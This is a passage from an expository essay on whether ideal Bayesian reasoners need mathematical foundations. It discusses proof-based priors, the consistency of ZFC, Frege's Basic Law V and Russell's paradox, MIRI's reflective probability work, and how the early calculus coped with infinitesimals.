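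Gaifman and Snir knew this and adopted a more lenient definition. They call a prior definable if arithmetic can define its values for elementary sentences, which combine claims such as H(1) and H(2) with "and", "or" and "not". These values determine all the others. For a fair coin they are easy to compute, since each sequence of k results has probability 1/2ᵏ. Mercier and colleagues object that elementary sentences contain no mathematics except the names of numbers. The part of the prior that arithmetic can define therefore leaves out the hypotheses that the rich language was supposed to express.

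The lenient definition suits a theory of learning from experience, which was Gaifman and Snir's main interest. They prove that as a reasoner observes more tosses, its credence in each hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. This happens with probability 1 according to the reasoner's own prior. But the fair-coin prior gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the results follow a computable rule, because there are only countably many such rules and each has probability 0. No evidence can then raise the reasoner's credence in that hypothesis above 0. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent hypotheses, and they prove that less dogmatic priors have to be more complex. Their reasoner learns only about the world, since it knows all of arithmetic from the start.

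### A prior based on proof

Mercier and colleagues look for a less demanding ideal. Simply dropping the Gaifman condition changes nothing, because it follows from the other two axioms if every world contains the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else. In such worlds, "some number has F" can be true only if F(0), F(1) or some later instance is true. They therefore replace truth in every world with provability in PA, extended to cover the added symbols:

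- If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

A reasoner with such a prior is deductively omniscient, but it may have any coherent credences in the sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Restoring the Gaifman condition would remove this freedom, because the condition lets a reasoner draw one conclusion from infinitely many separate cases, which no finite proof can do. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true. PA can confirm each case by a finite calculation, so for every n the reasoner has credence 1 that the conjecture holds up to n. The condition then forces credence 1 in the conjecture itself, even if PA cannot prove it. Mercier and colleagues apply the same step to more and more complex sentences to show that every credence in an arithmetical sentence would have to match the truth.

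*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends Gaifman's approach to a logic that can also generalize about properties. It also notes that the Gaifman condition conflicts with the strong Cournot principle, which says roughly that every sentence that could be true should have a credence above 0. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in PA, the Gaifman condition would still give its negation credence 0, even though the negation is consistent with PA.

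A standard construction shows that priors based on proof exist. We first accept the theorems of PA, then go through a list of all the sentences of the language. We accept each sentence unless the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case we accept its negation. The finished collection contains exactly one of A and not-A for every sentence A. The prior assigns credence 1 to each sentence in the collection and 0 to the rest.

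A computer can approximate this collection, but it may have to retract its answers. It accepts a sentence provisionally, searches for a refutation, and switches to the negation if it finds one. A switch early in the list may force changes further down. The answer for any given sentence changes only finitely many times, but in general nobody can tell whether the current answer is final. Logicians call a function that can be approximated this way limit-computable and place it at level Δ₂ of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks definable functions by complexity.

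Conditioning never changes a credence of 0 or 1, so a reasoner whose prior assigns only these values cannot learn. Mercier and colleagues avoid this by building several collections from different starting assumptions and averaging them. Suppose one collection starts from PA and "toss 1 lands heads", another starts from PA and "toss 1 does not land heads", and each gets half the weight. The reasoner then has credence 0.5 in heads and can update when the coin lands.

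No prior of this kind is computable. If a computer could calculate P to any accuracy, it could go through the list and choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the probability of the conjunction of its choices above 0. At least one of the two options always works, and the computer could find one by calculating both probabilities with increasing precision. Its choices would form a consistent extension of PA that settled every sentence, and Gödel's first theorem implies that no computer can produce one. Mercier and colleagues also rule out priors that a computer could only approximate from below, or only from above. Since P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), a lower bound on the probability of not-A gives an upper bound on the probability of A, so a computer that could approximate all the probabilities from below could compute them.

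Mercier and colleagues think a limit-computable prior is as useless to people as an undefinable one. Statisticians also use methods that are sure to reach the truth only in the limit, but they can often say how fast the error shrinks. For this prior, no computable bound on the error is possible, because such a bound would make the prior computable.

### Whether an ideal Bayesian would do mathematics

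The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) that an ideal Bayesian "has no need to do math". He was responding to a proposal to use known results as evidence for calculating the probabilities of conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Shalizi takes the possible worlds to be the structures in which the axioms are true. If the axioms prove the hypothesis or its negation, it is true in all worlds or in none, so its probability is already 1 or 0. If they prove neither, its probability may lie in between. In either case, a new theorem can't change the probability, because the theorem already had probability 1 before it was proved. Conditioning on the known advance of Mercury's orbit has no effect for the same reason.

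This is correct about the ideal, and it makes the ideal a poor model of mathematicians. Number theorists estimate that a random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰ that is about 1 in 230, and learning that the number is odd doubles the probability to 1 in 115. Such estimates help anyone looking for large primes, but the ideal reasoner has no use for them because it already knows whether any particular number is prime.

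The ideal reasoner would still have something to learn about sentences that its axioms leave open. If a trustworthy source told it that one of these was true, it could condition on this and change its credences in others. It could therefore learn mathematics from testimony but not from proofs, which mathematicians mostly try to rely on.

The LessWrong post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* replies that the probability axioms require only propositional omniscience. Someone who calculates the odds in poker has to be certain that the next card will be an ace or not an ace, but doesn't need to know whether Fermat's last theorem is true. The post gives the example of a language for describing regions of space and time, with sentences such as "there is an elephant between these two points". A probability distribution over combinations of these sentences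 makes the propositional truths certain but does not assign probabilities to theorems of arithmetic.

A commenter pointed out that the language cannot express Fermat's last theorem, so the theorem has no probability in it, rather than a probability below 1. Another offered a counterexample from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction in which the hypotheses are computer programs and shorter programs get more weight. One such program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and prints your current observations if it finds one. Calculating how much the observations support this program requires knowing whether it ever prints anything, and so whether the theorem is true. The post's author found this convincing, but doubted that it amounts to assigning the theorem a probability.

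The reply works for poker, but Putnam's first demand rules out a language that cannot express mathematics. A richer language can have a prior that is both propositionally omniscient and computable. One such prior assigns probability 1/2, independently, to every sentence not formed with "and", "or" or "not", including sentences that begin with "all" or "some". The probabilities of the other sentences are calculated from truth tables. A reasoner with this prior has credence 1/2 that every toss lands heads, but only 1/1024 that the first ten do. After learning that the first toss landed tails, it still has credence 1/2 that every toss lands heads.

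Mercier and colleagues reject priors that ignore what sentences imply, because such priors defeat the purpose of using a logical language. They want something in between and suggest requiring that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be able to conclude B. But if "A implies B" just means "not-A or B", the prior that treats sentences as independent already meets this requirement. A useful compromise would also have to connect generalizations with their instances.

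Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that nobody is obliged to follow a norm of rationality that no computer could follow. He presents this as a middle course in a dispute about bounded reasoners. Jennifer Carr objects that theories of such reasoners decide by convention which limitations excuse a person. They usually excuse a poor memory, for example, but not a bias. David Thorstad answers that the fixed architecture of a mind, such as the capacity of its working memory, can provide a principled boundary. What is rational would then still depend on the person. Lopez-Wild instead holds everyone to the standard of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer without limits on time or memory.

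Lopez-Wild's main result is that the coherent credences of a bounded agent have to be countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate alternatives add up to the probability that one of them is true. A lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning violates this condition. Each number must have probability 0, since any larger equal chance would make the total exceed 1, but the set of all numbers has probability 1. Suppose a machine receives the members of a set one at a time and has to estimate the set's probability to within a quarter. After receiving the numbers from 1 to m, it cannot determine whether the set contains all numbers, with probability 1, or only those m numbers, with probability 0, and no estimate is within a quarter of both.

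The conclusion depends on how the machine receives the set. If it receives a finite description, such as "all numbers except 3 and 8", it can output 0 for finite sets and 1 for sets that contain all but finitely many numbers. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that his proof depends on his choice of mathematical framework, which he defends as the standard one.

His principle implies that nobody ought to have a deductively omniscient prior over arithmetic, since no Turing machine can calculate one. On this view, people are not irrational for failing to know every theorem of PA, even if thinking takes them no time or effort. The principle does not justify the pi bettor's uncertainty, because a Turing machine can compute any digit of pi. Guessing is reasonable in that case only because the computation takes time and effort.

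### What ideal reasoners know about consistency

"ZFC is consistent" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so the arithmetic sentence states that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of ZFC.

Suppose ZFC is inconsistent. Then some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and this fact is provable in PA by a finite calculation. PA is much weaker than ZFC, but checking a proof takes only arithmetic. "ZFC is inconsistent" is therefore a theorem of PA, and a reasoner certain of every theorem of PA is certain of it, even if the shortest proof of the contradiction is too long for anyone to write down.

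Suppose that ZFC is consistent. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, ZFC does not prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent either, because ZFC proves everything that PA does. Assuming that the theorems of PA are true, PA also doesn't prove that ZFC is inconsistent. The reasoner may therefore have any credence in the consistency of ZFC. The averaging method gives it a credence of 0.5 if one collection starts from PA and "ZFC is consistent" and the other starts from PA and "ZFC is inconsistent".

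An arithmetically omniscient reasoner, by contrast, must assign credence 1 to the consistency of ZFC. For every n, a finite calculation confirms that no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so the reasoner assigns credence 1 to each of these facts. The Gaifman condition then requires credence 1 that no number encodes such a proof.

| Reasoner | Simplest possible prior | If ZFC is inconsistent | If ZFC is consistent |
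|---|---|---|---|
| Propositionally omniscient | Computable | May be unsure | May be unsure |
| Certain of all theorems of PA | Limit-computable | Certain that it is inconsistent | May be unsure |
| Arithmetically omniscient | Not definable in arithmetic | Certain that it is inconsistent | Certain that it is consistent |

Deductive omniscience is therefore enough for the first premise of the argument for foundations, that an omniscient reasoner never unknowingly holds inconsistent assumptions. But it does not make the reasoner sure that its assumptions are consistent. The reasoner in the middle row may doubt that PA is consistent while being certain of every axiom of PA. Someone looking at its prior from outside could conclude that PA is consistent, because no coherent prior assigns probability 1 to every member of an inconsistent set.

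The reasoner could reach the same conclusion if it knew that it was certain of every theorem of PA and noticed that it wasn't certain that ZFC is inconsistent. It could then infer that "ZFC is inconsistent" is not a theorem of PA, and hence that ZFC is consistent. But this inference uses knowledge of its own credences, which the theorems of PA don't provide. So slowness at deriving consequences is not the only reason mathematicians want assurance that ZFC is consistent, since a reasoner that had already derived all the consequences of PA might want it too.

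### Whether the ideal can replace a foundation

All of these priors assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, so stating them requires exact rules for what counts as a sentence. An ideal prior therefore depends on part of a formal foundation, even though an omniscient reasoner would not need proofs to catch its mistakes. A foundation also needs axioms. The prior that treats sentences as independent needs no axioms, but it cannot connect a generalization with its instances.

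A prior based on proof needs axioms. Mercier and colleagues note that another theory can replace PA in the definition, and each choice gives a different ideal. With ZFC, the reasoner would be certain of every theorem of set theory, but if ZFC is inconsistent, no such prior exists. A reasoner who starts from PA could reject any inconsistent candidate foundation, but would need other grounds to choose among the consistent ones.

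The Gaifman–Snir reasoner needs no axioms for the whole numbers, because it already knows every truth about them. It might still need axioms for other subjects. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, not a sentence of arithmetic. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when either the hypothesis or its negation is added. The reasoner would know whether both extensions are consistent, but not whether either is true of sets. It also would not know which one a speaker had in mind, just as it would not know whether a speaker meant Euclidean or hyperbolic geometry.

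People also need ordinary mathematics to reason about these ideals. Gaifman and Snir describe their approach as compatible with Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms for probability, since one can identify each sentence with the set of worlds in which it is true. Their proofs use theorems about infinite collections of such sets. Someone who doubted set theory could not remove the doubt by studying an ideal reasoner whose properties were proved with set theory, although a much weaker theory might be enough for most of the proofs.

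Putnam's first demand makes a theory of sets hard to avoid. According to Mercier and colleagues, physics and statistics need a language at least as expressive as second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of whole numbers as well as the numbers themselves. They expect computable priors to be even harder to find for such a language. Anyone who wanted to base a prior for it on proof would first have to decide, without contradiction, which sets exist.

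## Frege's law of extensions and Russell's paradox

Gottlob Frege, a mathematician at Jena, wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic, so that anyone who accepted the laws of logic would also have to accept the laws of number. He designed a formal system for this purpose, called its axioms basic laws, and published the first volume of his proofs, *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (*Basic Laws of Arithmetic*), in 1893.

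Frege defined numbers as extensions of concepts. The extension of a concept is the collection of all the things that fall under it, treated as an object in its own right. Basic Law V gives the condition for two concepts F and G to have the same extension:

ext(F) = ext(G) if and only if, for every x, F(x) if and only if G(x).

For example, "even prime number" and "positive square root of 4" have the same extension, because 2 is the only thing that falls under each. In his foreword, Frege predicted that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over this law. But he thought the law was what logicians already had in mind when they talked about extensions.

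### From Basic Law V to a contradiction

Naive comprehension is the principle that every condition determines a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Frege did not list it as a basic law, but it follows from Law V. Cantini and Bruni explain in *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* (2007) that, for Frege, x is in y if and only if y is the extension of some concept that x falls under. So anything that falls under F is in ext(F). Conversely, if x is in ext(F), then x falls under some concept G with ext(G) = ext(F). By Law V, the same things fall under F and G, so x falls under F. Frege's language has a name for the extension of every concept it can express, so every condition determines a set.

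The contradiction takes only a few more lines:

1. Let r be the extension of the concept "x is not in x".
2. For every x, x is in r if and only if x is not in x (naive comprehension).
3. r is in r if and only if r is not in r (line 2, with r for x).
4. If r is in r, then by line 3 it is not. So r is not in r.
5. By line 3 again, r is in r, which contradicts line 4.

The problem lies in the half of Law V that assigns different extensions to concepts with different instances. Suppose there were only two objects. A concept could apply to neither, to both, or to either one alone, which makes four concepts but leaves only two objects to serve as their extensions. With n objects there are 2ⁿ concepts, which is always more than n. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had proved the corresponding result for infinite collections. Bertrand Russell found his paradox in May 1901 while studying the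 contradictions that Cantor's theorem seemed to produce.

### Frege's reply and his repair

Russell wrote to Frege on 16 June 1902, while the second volume was in press. He stated the paradox first for a predicate that cannot be predicated of itself, and then for classes. Frege replied on 22 June that he was thunderstruck, and he corrected Russell's wording. The version about predicates cannot arise in Frege's system, because a concept there applies only to objects and never to itself. The version about classes can arise, because the extension of a concept is an object. Frege concluded that Law V was false. He also saw that something was wrong with his argument in the first volume that every expression in his system refers to something definite. If that argument had been correct, it would have ruled out a contradiction.

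In an appendix dated October 1902, Frege proposed a weaker law, under which two concepts have the same extension if they agree about every object other than that extension itself. This blocks line 3 of the derivation, because r is now the only object that can be in r without meeting the condition.

The new law failed too. Two concepts with the same extension can now differ only about that extension itself, so each object can be the extension of at most two concepts. Three objects can therefore be the extensions of at most six concepts, but with three objects there are eight concepts. The Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski showed in 1938 that the repaired law leaves room for only one object, whereas Frege's system already treats two truth values, the True and the False, as objects. Frege seems to have given up on the repair within a few years. The contradiction in the original system went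 unnoticed for nine years and the one in the repaired system for about 35, probably because few people were still working with the repaired system.

### What Cantor, Burali-Forti and Zermelo knew

Several mathematicians had found similar contradictions before Russell wrote to Frege. In 1897 Cesare Burali-Forti published an argument about the ordinals, the numbers that measure the length of ordered sequences, including infinite ones. If all the ordinals formed such a sequence, it would have its own ordinal, which would have to be greater than every ordinal in the sequence, including itself. Burali-Forti presented this as a proof that the ordinals cannot all be arranged in order, rather than as a paradox. Cantini and Bruni describe proving this as an impossible aim.

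Cantor had noticed difficulties of this kind by 1895. In a letter to Richard Dedekind on 31 August 1899, he considered the set of all conceivable sets. It would have the greatest possible size, but by his own theorem the set of its subsets would be larger. Cantor concluded that some collections are "inconsistent" and cannot be treated as single wholes. He had no exact rule for identifying them, and in 1904 David Hilbert still regarded the distinction as subjective.

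Ernst Zermelo, in Hilbert's circle at Göttingen, found Russell's paradox independently. He showed that no set can contain all of its own subsets as elements, by considering those elements that are not elements of themselves. The philosopher Edmund Husserl recorded the argument in April 1902. Hilbert found contradictions of his own, but the Göttingen mathematicians published none of this because they regarded paradoxes as temporary difficulties in a growing subject.

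Informal set theory mostly did not rely on naive comprehension. In an 1885 review of an earlier book by Frege, Cantor had objected to basing numbers on extensions, because the extension of a concept generally has no definite size. Mathematicians who used sets usually started with a collection they already had, such as the real numbers, and picked out the members that met some condition. This method is much safer, and Zermelo later made it an axiom. Dedekind was an exception. In an 1888 book, he tried to prove that an infinite set exists by considering the totality of everything he could think about. After learning of the paradoxes, he held back a new edition for years.

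### What exact rules contributed

Frege's system was formal and still contained a hidden inconsistency, so formality alone does not prevent one. A proof checker would not have caught it, because the fault lay in an axiom and not in Frege's reasoning from it. Russell reached the paradox from Cantor's theorem, and Zermelo reached it using ordinary mathematical language, so exact rules did not lead to its discovery either.

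Exact rules made the refutation short and conclusive. Frege couldn't answer that Russell had misunderstood what an extension was, because Law V stated the system's assumptions about extensions. He accepted the result within a week. Burali-Forti's argument, by contrast, left mathematicians unsure whether it exposed a contradiction or proved a theorem. The same uncertainty arose in 1905, when Julius König considered the real numbers definable in finitely many words. If the real numbers can be put in a suitable order, there is a first one that can't be defined in this way, but that description defines it. König blamed the assumption that certain infinite collections are sets. Jules Richard, who had published a related paradox slightly earlier, blamed definitions that refer to a totality containing the thing defined. Without exact rules for what counts as a definition, neither could settle the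 matter by proof.

Frege's case also confirms that premise 3 of the argument for foundations is too strong in claiming that exact rules show which assumption is at fault. The derivation of Russell's paradox uses Law V, classical logic and the assumption that "x is not in x" expresses a concept. Frege blamed Law V, which he had always found less evident than his other laws. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Russell saw two possible solutions: some conditions determine no class, or some classes do not count as single things. He sketched a theory of types, which sorts objects into levels (individuals, classes of individuals, classes of those classes and so on) and makes "x is in x" meaningless. He then found a similar paradox about propositions. Sorting propositions into types as well would have removed it, but he thought this harsh and artificial. Hilbert thought that traditional logic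 was inadequate and that a concept is legitimate only if the axioms defining it are consistent. All three accepted that there was a contradiction, and the proof was compatible with each diagnosis.

A formal system does let people test such diagnoses. Richard Heck proved in 1996 that Law V is consistent if the conditions that define concepts may not generalize about concepts. This restriction excludes "x is not in x", because Frege's definition of "in" uses "some concept". Frege's proofs also show that he used Law V mainly to derive the principle that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when one can pair them off. George Boolos proved in 1987 that this principle is consistent with the rest of Frege's logic, provided that second-order arithmetic is consistent. Together they yield the usual laws of arithmetic, so most of Frege's work on arithmetic survives without Law V. Exact rules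 therefore let people list the assumptions that could be responsible for a contradiction and test what follows if they drop one. Premise 3 should claim no more than that.

### Frege's credence in Law V

Law V and the rest of Frege's logic together entail a contradiction. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that is certain of the rest of that logic therefore gives Law V credence 0 from the start and doesn't need Russell's letter to find the problem. Propositional omniscience would not be enough to guarantee this, because the derivation depends on the meaning of "every" and "some".

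Frege's credence that his laws were consistent was high, and reasonably so, given what he had derived. Suppose it started at 0.9, and that if the laws were inconsistent, a contradiction had a 20% chance of turning up in his work by 1902. Nine years without one would raise his credence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.92. If the chance had been 80%, his credence would have risen to about 0.98. The smaller increase is more realistic, because Frege spent those years proving the theorems he wanted, not looking for contradictions. Christiano's algorithm is meant to allow this kind of learning, since MIRI describes it as still able to update correctly on evidence.

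Russell's proof reduces the credence to 0 in either case. This doesn't mean that Frege should have become less confident that 7 + 5 = 12. His formal proofs no longer supported the equation, because an inconsistent system also proves that 7 + 5 = 13, but he still had the reasons for believing it that he had before he proved it formally. He did lose his explanation of why arithmetic is true. That is a serious loss for a philosopher of mathematics, though someone who only wants to calculate can ignore it.

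### A logic for unnoticed contradictions

A drop in one credence does not determine how a person should revise their other beliefs. Gogoladze's master's thesis, *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents* (University of Amsterdam, 2016), proposes a logic in which an agent can hold inconsistent beliefs until it notices the inconsistency. The agent's explicit beliefs need not include their consequences, and the only restriction is that they may not include ⊥, a symbol for an outright contradiction. Its implicit beliefs are everything that follows from its explicit beliefs and background assumptions. In these terms, Frege's explicit beliefs in 1893 were acceptable, although he implicitly believed every sentence.

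Deleting beliefs is a poor way to deal with a contradiction. Suppose the agent believes p and "p implies q", infers q, and then learns that q implies ⊥. If it drops only q, it will infer q again. Gogoladze therefore has the agent store pieces of evidence, which may include ⊥, and recompute its beliefs from them after every change. The agent finds the largest sets of stored sentences that do not contain ⊥ and that include every stored sentence that follows from their members by modus ponens (from A and "A implies B", infer B). It then believes only the sentences that are in all of these sets.

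One of her examples fits Frege's situation. Let V be Law V and S the sentence that Russell's set r exists. After the letter, the store contains V, "V implies S", S, "S implies ⊥" and ⊥. There are three largest acceptable sets:

- V, "V implies S" and S
- "V implies S" and "S implies ⊥"
- V and "S implies ⊥"

No sentence is in all three sets, so the agent gives up Law V and both steps of the argument against it. This is more cautious than necessary. The agent can avoid it by classifying the two steps as hard evidence, which it treats as infallible and must include in every set. Only the second set then remains, and the agent gives up Law V and S and keeps the logic. Frege made the same choice, but the model reproduces it only because the agent decided beforehand that the steps were more secure than the law.

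The model also requires very little logical competence. An agent may explicitly believe a sentence of the form "A and not-A" as long as it has not added ⊥ to its store. Hacking's theory had the same weakness. The store also does not record how the agent arrived at ⊥, a limitation Gogoladze acknowledges. When the agent notices one contradiction, it therefore has to deal at the same time with every other sentence A for which it has stored both A and "A implies ⊥". She suggests adding derivations to the logic. A formal proof of the kind Frege wrote would supply this record.

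### Keeping naive comprehension

Some logicians prefer to keep naive comprehension and change the logic that derives a contradiction from it. In the many-valued logics of Jan Łukasiewicz, a sentence can have a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If A has value a and B has value b, then "not-A" has value 1 − a, and "A implies B" has value 1 if a ≤ b and 1 − a + b otherwise. Let v be the value of "r is in r". Line 3 of the derivation requires that v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2. Line 4 then fails because "If r is in r, then r is not in r" has value 1, but "r is not in r" has value 1/2.

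Adding a single middle value isn't enough, however. Let c be the set of all x such that if x is in x, then if x is in x, ⊥. If "c is in c" has value v, the inner conditional has value 1 − v, and the whole condition has the smaller of the values 2 − 2v and 1. Comprehension requires this to equal v, so v = 2/3. A logic whose only values are 0, 1/2 and 1 lacks this value, so the contradiction returns. Repeating "if x is in x" n times requires the value n/(n + 1). Any finite set of values lacks n/(n + 1) for some n, so adding finitely many values doesn't avoid the contradiction, as Moh Shaw-Kwei showed in 1954.

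The version with infinitely many values can assign values to all these sentences. Thoralf Skolem proved in 1957 that it is consistent with comprehension for conditions that do not contain "all" or "some". Richard White published a proof for all conditions in 1979, but other logicians have since reported a gap in it. Even if White's result is correct, the theory does not do what Frege wanted. It becomes inconsistent if one adds the principle that sets with the same members are identical. Petr Hájek showed in 2005 that it also becomes inconsistent if one adds a set of natural numbers with a simple form of induction, which is the usual way of obtaining the arithmetic for which Frege wanted extensions.

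### A probabilistic truth predicate

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász applied a related idea to truth. One way to get a truth predicate despite Tarski's theorem is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they object that the resulting language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that many harmless properties become undefined too. They instead propose a language with a symbol P for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to the language's sentences.

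The central condition is a reflection principle. If a < P(φ) < b, then the reasoner gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". So it knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If you were certain that your probability was below 30%, you would give the sentence probability 1. If you were certain that your probability was 30% or more, you would give it probability 0. You avoid both contradictions by assigning it 30% and being certain that your probability is within any given distance of 30%, but remaining unsure whether it is slightly below.

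A suitable assignment of probabilities exists by a fixed-point theorem, but the proof does not provide a way to calculate it. Christiano later asked whether such an assignment could be definable and could satisfy reflection about its own definition. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up this question and, as its title indicates, aims for limit computability, the level of complexity that priors based on proof in PA can reach. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses axioms to treat the probabilities of sentences about probability. Under these axioms, probability 1 does not entail truth, so one might hope that a theory could support its own acceptance without conflicting with Gödel's theorems.

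The result of 2013 does not restore naive comprehension. Yudkowsky mentioned "whispers" of a set theory in which every condition φ has a set S with P(x ∈ S) = P(φ(x)), but added that it was not in the preliminary report and might well not work out. MIRI announced a separate paper on an application to set theory. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked out that in such a theory the sentence "r is in r" would need probability 1/2. This resembles Łukasiewicz's solution, but the two treat compound sentences differently:

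| Sentence | Value in Łukasiewicz's logic | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| r is in r | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| r is in r or r is not in r | 1/2 | 1 |
| r is in r if and only if r is not in r | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, "or" takes the larger of the two values. In Łukasiewicz's logic, comprehension holds for r, but it is not fully certain that r is either in r or not. The probabilistic theory would keep classical logic, so the reasoner would be certain that comprehension fails for r. The only remaining requirement would be that the two sides have equal probabilities.

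The theorem about truth also assumes a consistent theory to which one can add the symbol P, so anyone who hoped to use these probabilities in place of a foundation would need a consistent foundation first. Another commenter pointed out that if the theory is ZFC, the draft did not let the conditions that define sets include P.

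## The early calculus, which worked without secure foundations

Isaac Newton worked out the main methods of the calculus in the 1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz found them independently in the 1670s. Until the nineteenth century, mathematicians had no agreed explanation of why the methods gave correct answers. The methods relied on infinitesimals, quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number but not zero, and the rules for using them seemed to contradict one another. Nearly every mathematician and astronomer in Europe depended on the calculus for about 150 years, even though it lacked the exactness of Frege's system, which few people used.

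### The derivative of x²

The derivative of a function is its rate of change, or the slope of its graph. To find the derivative of x², let x increase by an infinitesimal amount o, the symbol Newton used. Then x² increases by (x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o². The rest of the calculation is:

1. Divide the increase by o, which gives (2xo + o²)/o.
2. Cancel o, which leaves 2x + o.
3. Discard the remaining o, which leaves 2x.

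Step 2 divides by o, so it is valid only if o is not zero, but step 3 gives exactly 2x only if o is zero. The answer is still right. At x = 3 the formula gives a slope of 6, and calculating the slope with o = 0.001 gives 6.001.

The philosopher George Berkeley called the vanishing increments of the calculus "the Ghosts of departed Quantities" in *The Analyst* (1734). He objected that no true conclusion can justly be drawn from inconsistent assumptions, and argued that anyone who gives up an assumption must also give up whatever they derived from it. The derivation of 2x + o assumes that o is not zero, so a mathematician who then sets o to zero has no right to keep the 2x. Setting o to zero at the start would have given 0/0, which has no value.

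Berkeley did not dispute the results. He held that principles must prove conclusions and not the reverse, so correct answers did not meet his objection. He attributed them to two errors that cancel out. He showed this for the parabola, but he used the tangent that Greek geometers had already found, which the calculation was supposed to establish. *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013) mentions this circularity and separates Berkeley's logical criticism from his metaphysical one, which it calls outdated.

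### What people achieved with it

In the year Berkeley's book appeared, Leonhard Euler found that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. His argument treated an infinite series as if it were a polynomial, a step he could not justify, but the result matched the value of about 1.644934 that he had already calculated for the sum. Jean d'Alembert published an equation for the motion of a vibrating string in 1747, and Euler published equations for the flow of fluids in 1757. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and their date for its closest approach to the sun in 1759 was wrong by only about a month.

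The mathematicians who developed the early calculus reasoned well without a formal foundation, so one is not strictly necessary for good mathematical reasoning. The closest thing they had was Euclid's geometry, which has no infinitesimals and whose proofs a machine could not have checked as written. Their success does not refute the weaker claim that formal foundations make reasoning more reliable.

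### Keeping the steps apart

By explosion, "o is zero" and "o is not zero" together imply every sentence. Nobody used the calculus in this way, but avoiding explosion is not enough to prevent absurd results, because ordinary algebra also makes all numbers equal. If o is zero, then 1 × o = 2 × o, and since o is also not zero, dividing both sides by o gives 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying that by any number shows that the number equals 0. Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer show in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus* that a formal version of the calculus that only weakens the logic of "not" still proves everything.

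Mathematicians avoided such results by doing things in a fixed order. They divided by o first and discarded it last, and they did not divide by it again afterwards. Brown and Priest (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, propose a model of this practice. A reasoner divides its assumptions into consistent groups, called chunks, and lets only certain conclusions pass ("permeate") from one chunk to another. The derivative of x² needs two chunks:

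- The source chunk contains ordinary algebra, the assumption that o is not zero, and the definition of the derivative as ((x + o)² − x²)/o.
- The target chunk contains ordinary algebra and the assumption that o is zero.
- Only equations that give the derivative without dividing by o may pass from the source to the target.

In the source chunk, the reasoner assumes that o is not zero and derives that the derivative is 2x + o. The reasoner then carries this equation, but not the assumption, into the target chunk. The target chunk assumes that o is zero, so the derivative there is 2x, and neither chunk contains both assumptions.

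Bergstra and Bethke (2014), in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions*, state the general rule exactly. Let S be the source, T the target and ρ the set of sentences that may pass. Write Cn(X) for everything that follows from X in classical logic. The reasoner's conclusions are then

Cn(T ∪ (Cn(S) ∩ ρ)).

Each chunk uses classical logic, so a contradiction within one would still make everything provable there. The method is therefore safe only if the sentences that pass into the target chunk are consistent with it and with each other. If "o is not zero" could pass, the target would contain a contradiction.

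Bergstra and Bethke apply the method to school arithmetic. The numerator of 1/2 is 1 and the numerator of 2/4 is 2, but 1/2 = 2/4, so it seems that 1 = 2. They put the rules for numerators and denominators in the source chunk and do not let them pass to the target, which contains the rule that cancels common factors. To prove that this avoids contradiction, they describe number systems in which the axioms of each chunk are true. Newton and Leibniz could keep the steps of their reasoning about infinitesimals apart, but they could not prove that this was enough.

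Chris Mortensen, a logician who works on inconsistent theories, doubts that chunk and permeate can justify a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* gives the objection that anyone who believes a conclusion because of some premises should believe all of those premises equally, so an argument that uses them together should eventually be available. In a note to a paper he wrote with Benham and Priest on the physicist Paul Dirac's delta function, Mortensen calls the method a heuristic. Dirac's function is zero everywhere except at one point, yet the area under it is 1, which is impossible for an ordinary function. Physicists calculated with it successfully, but mathematicians still looked for consistent definitions. According to Mortensen, this took them 30 years, until Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions.

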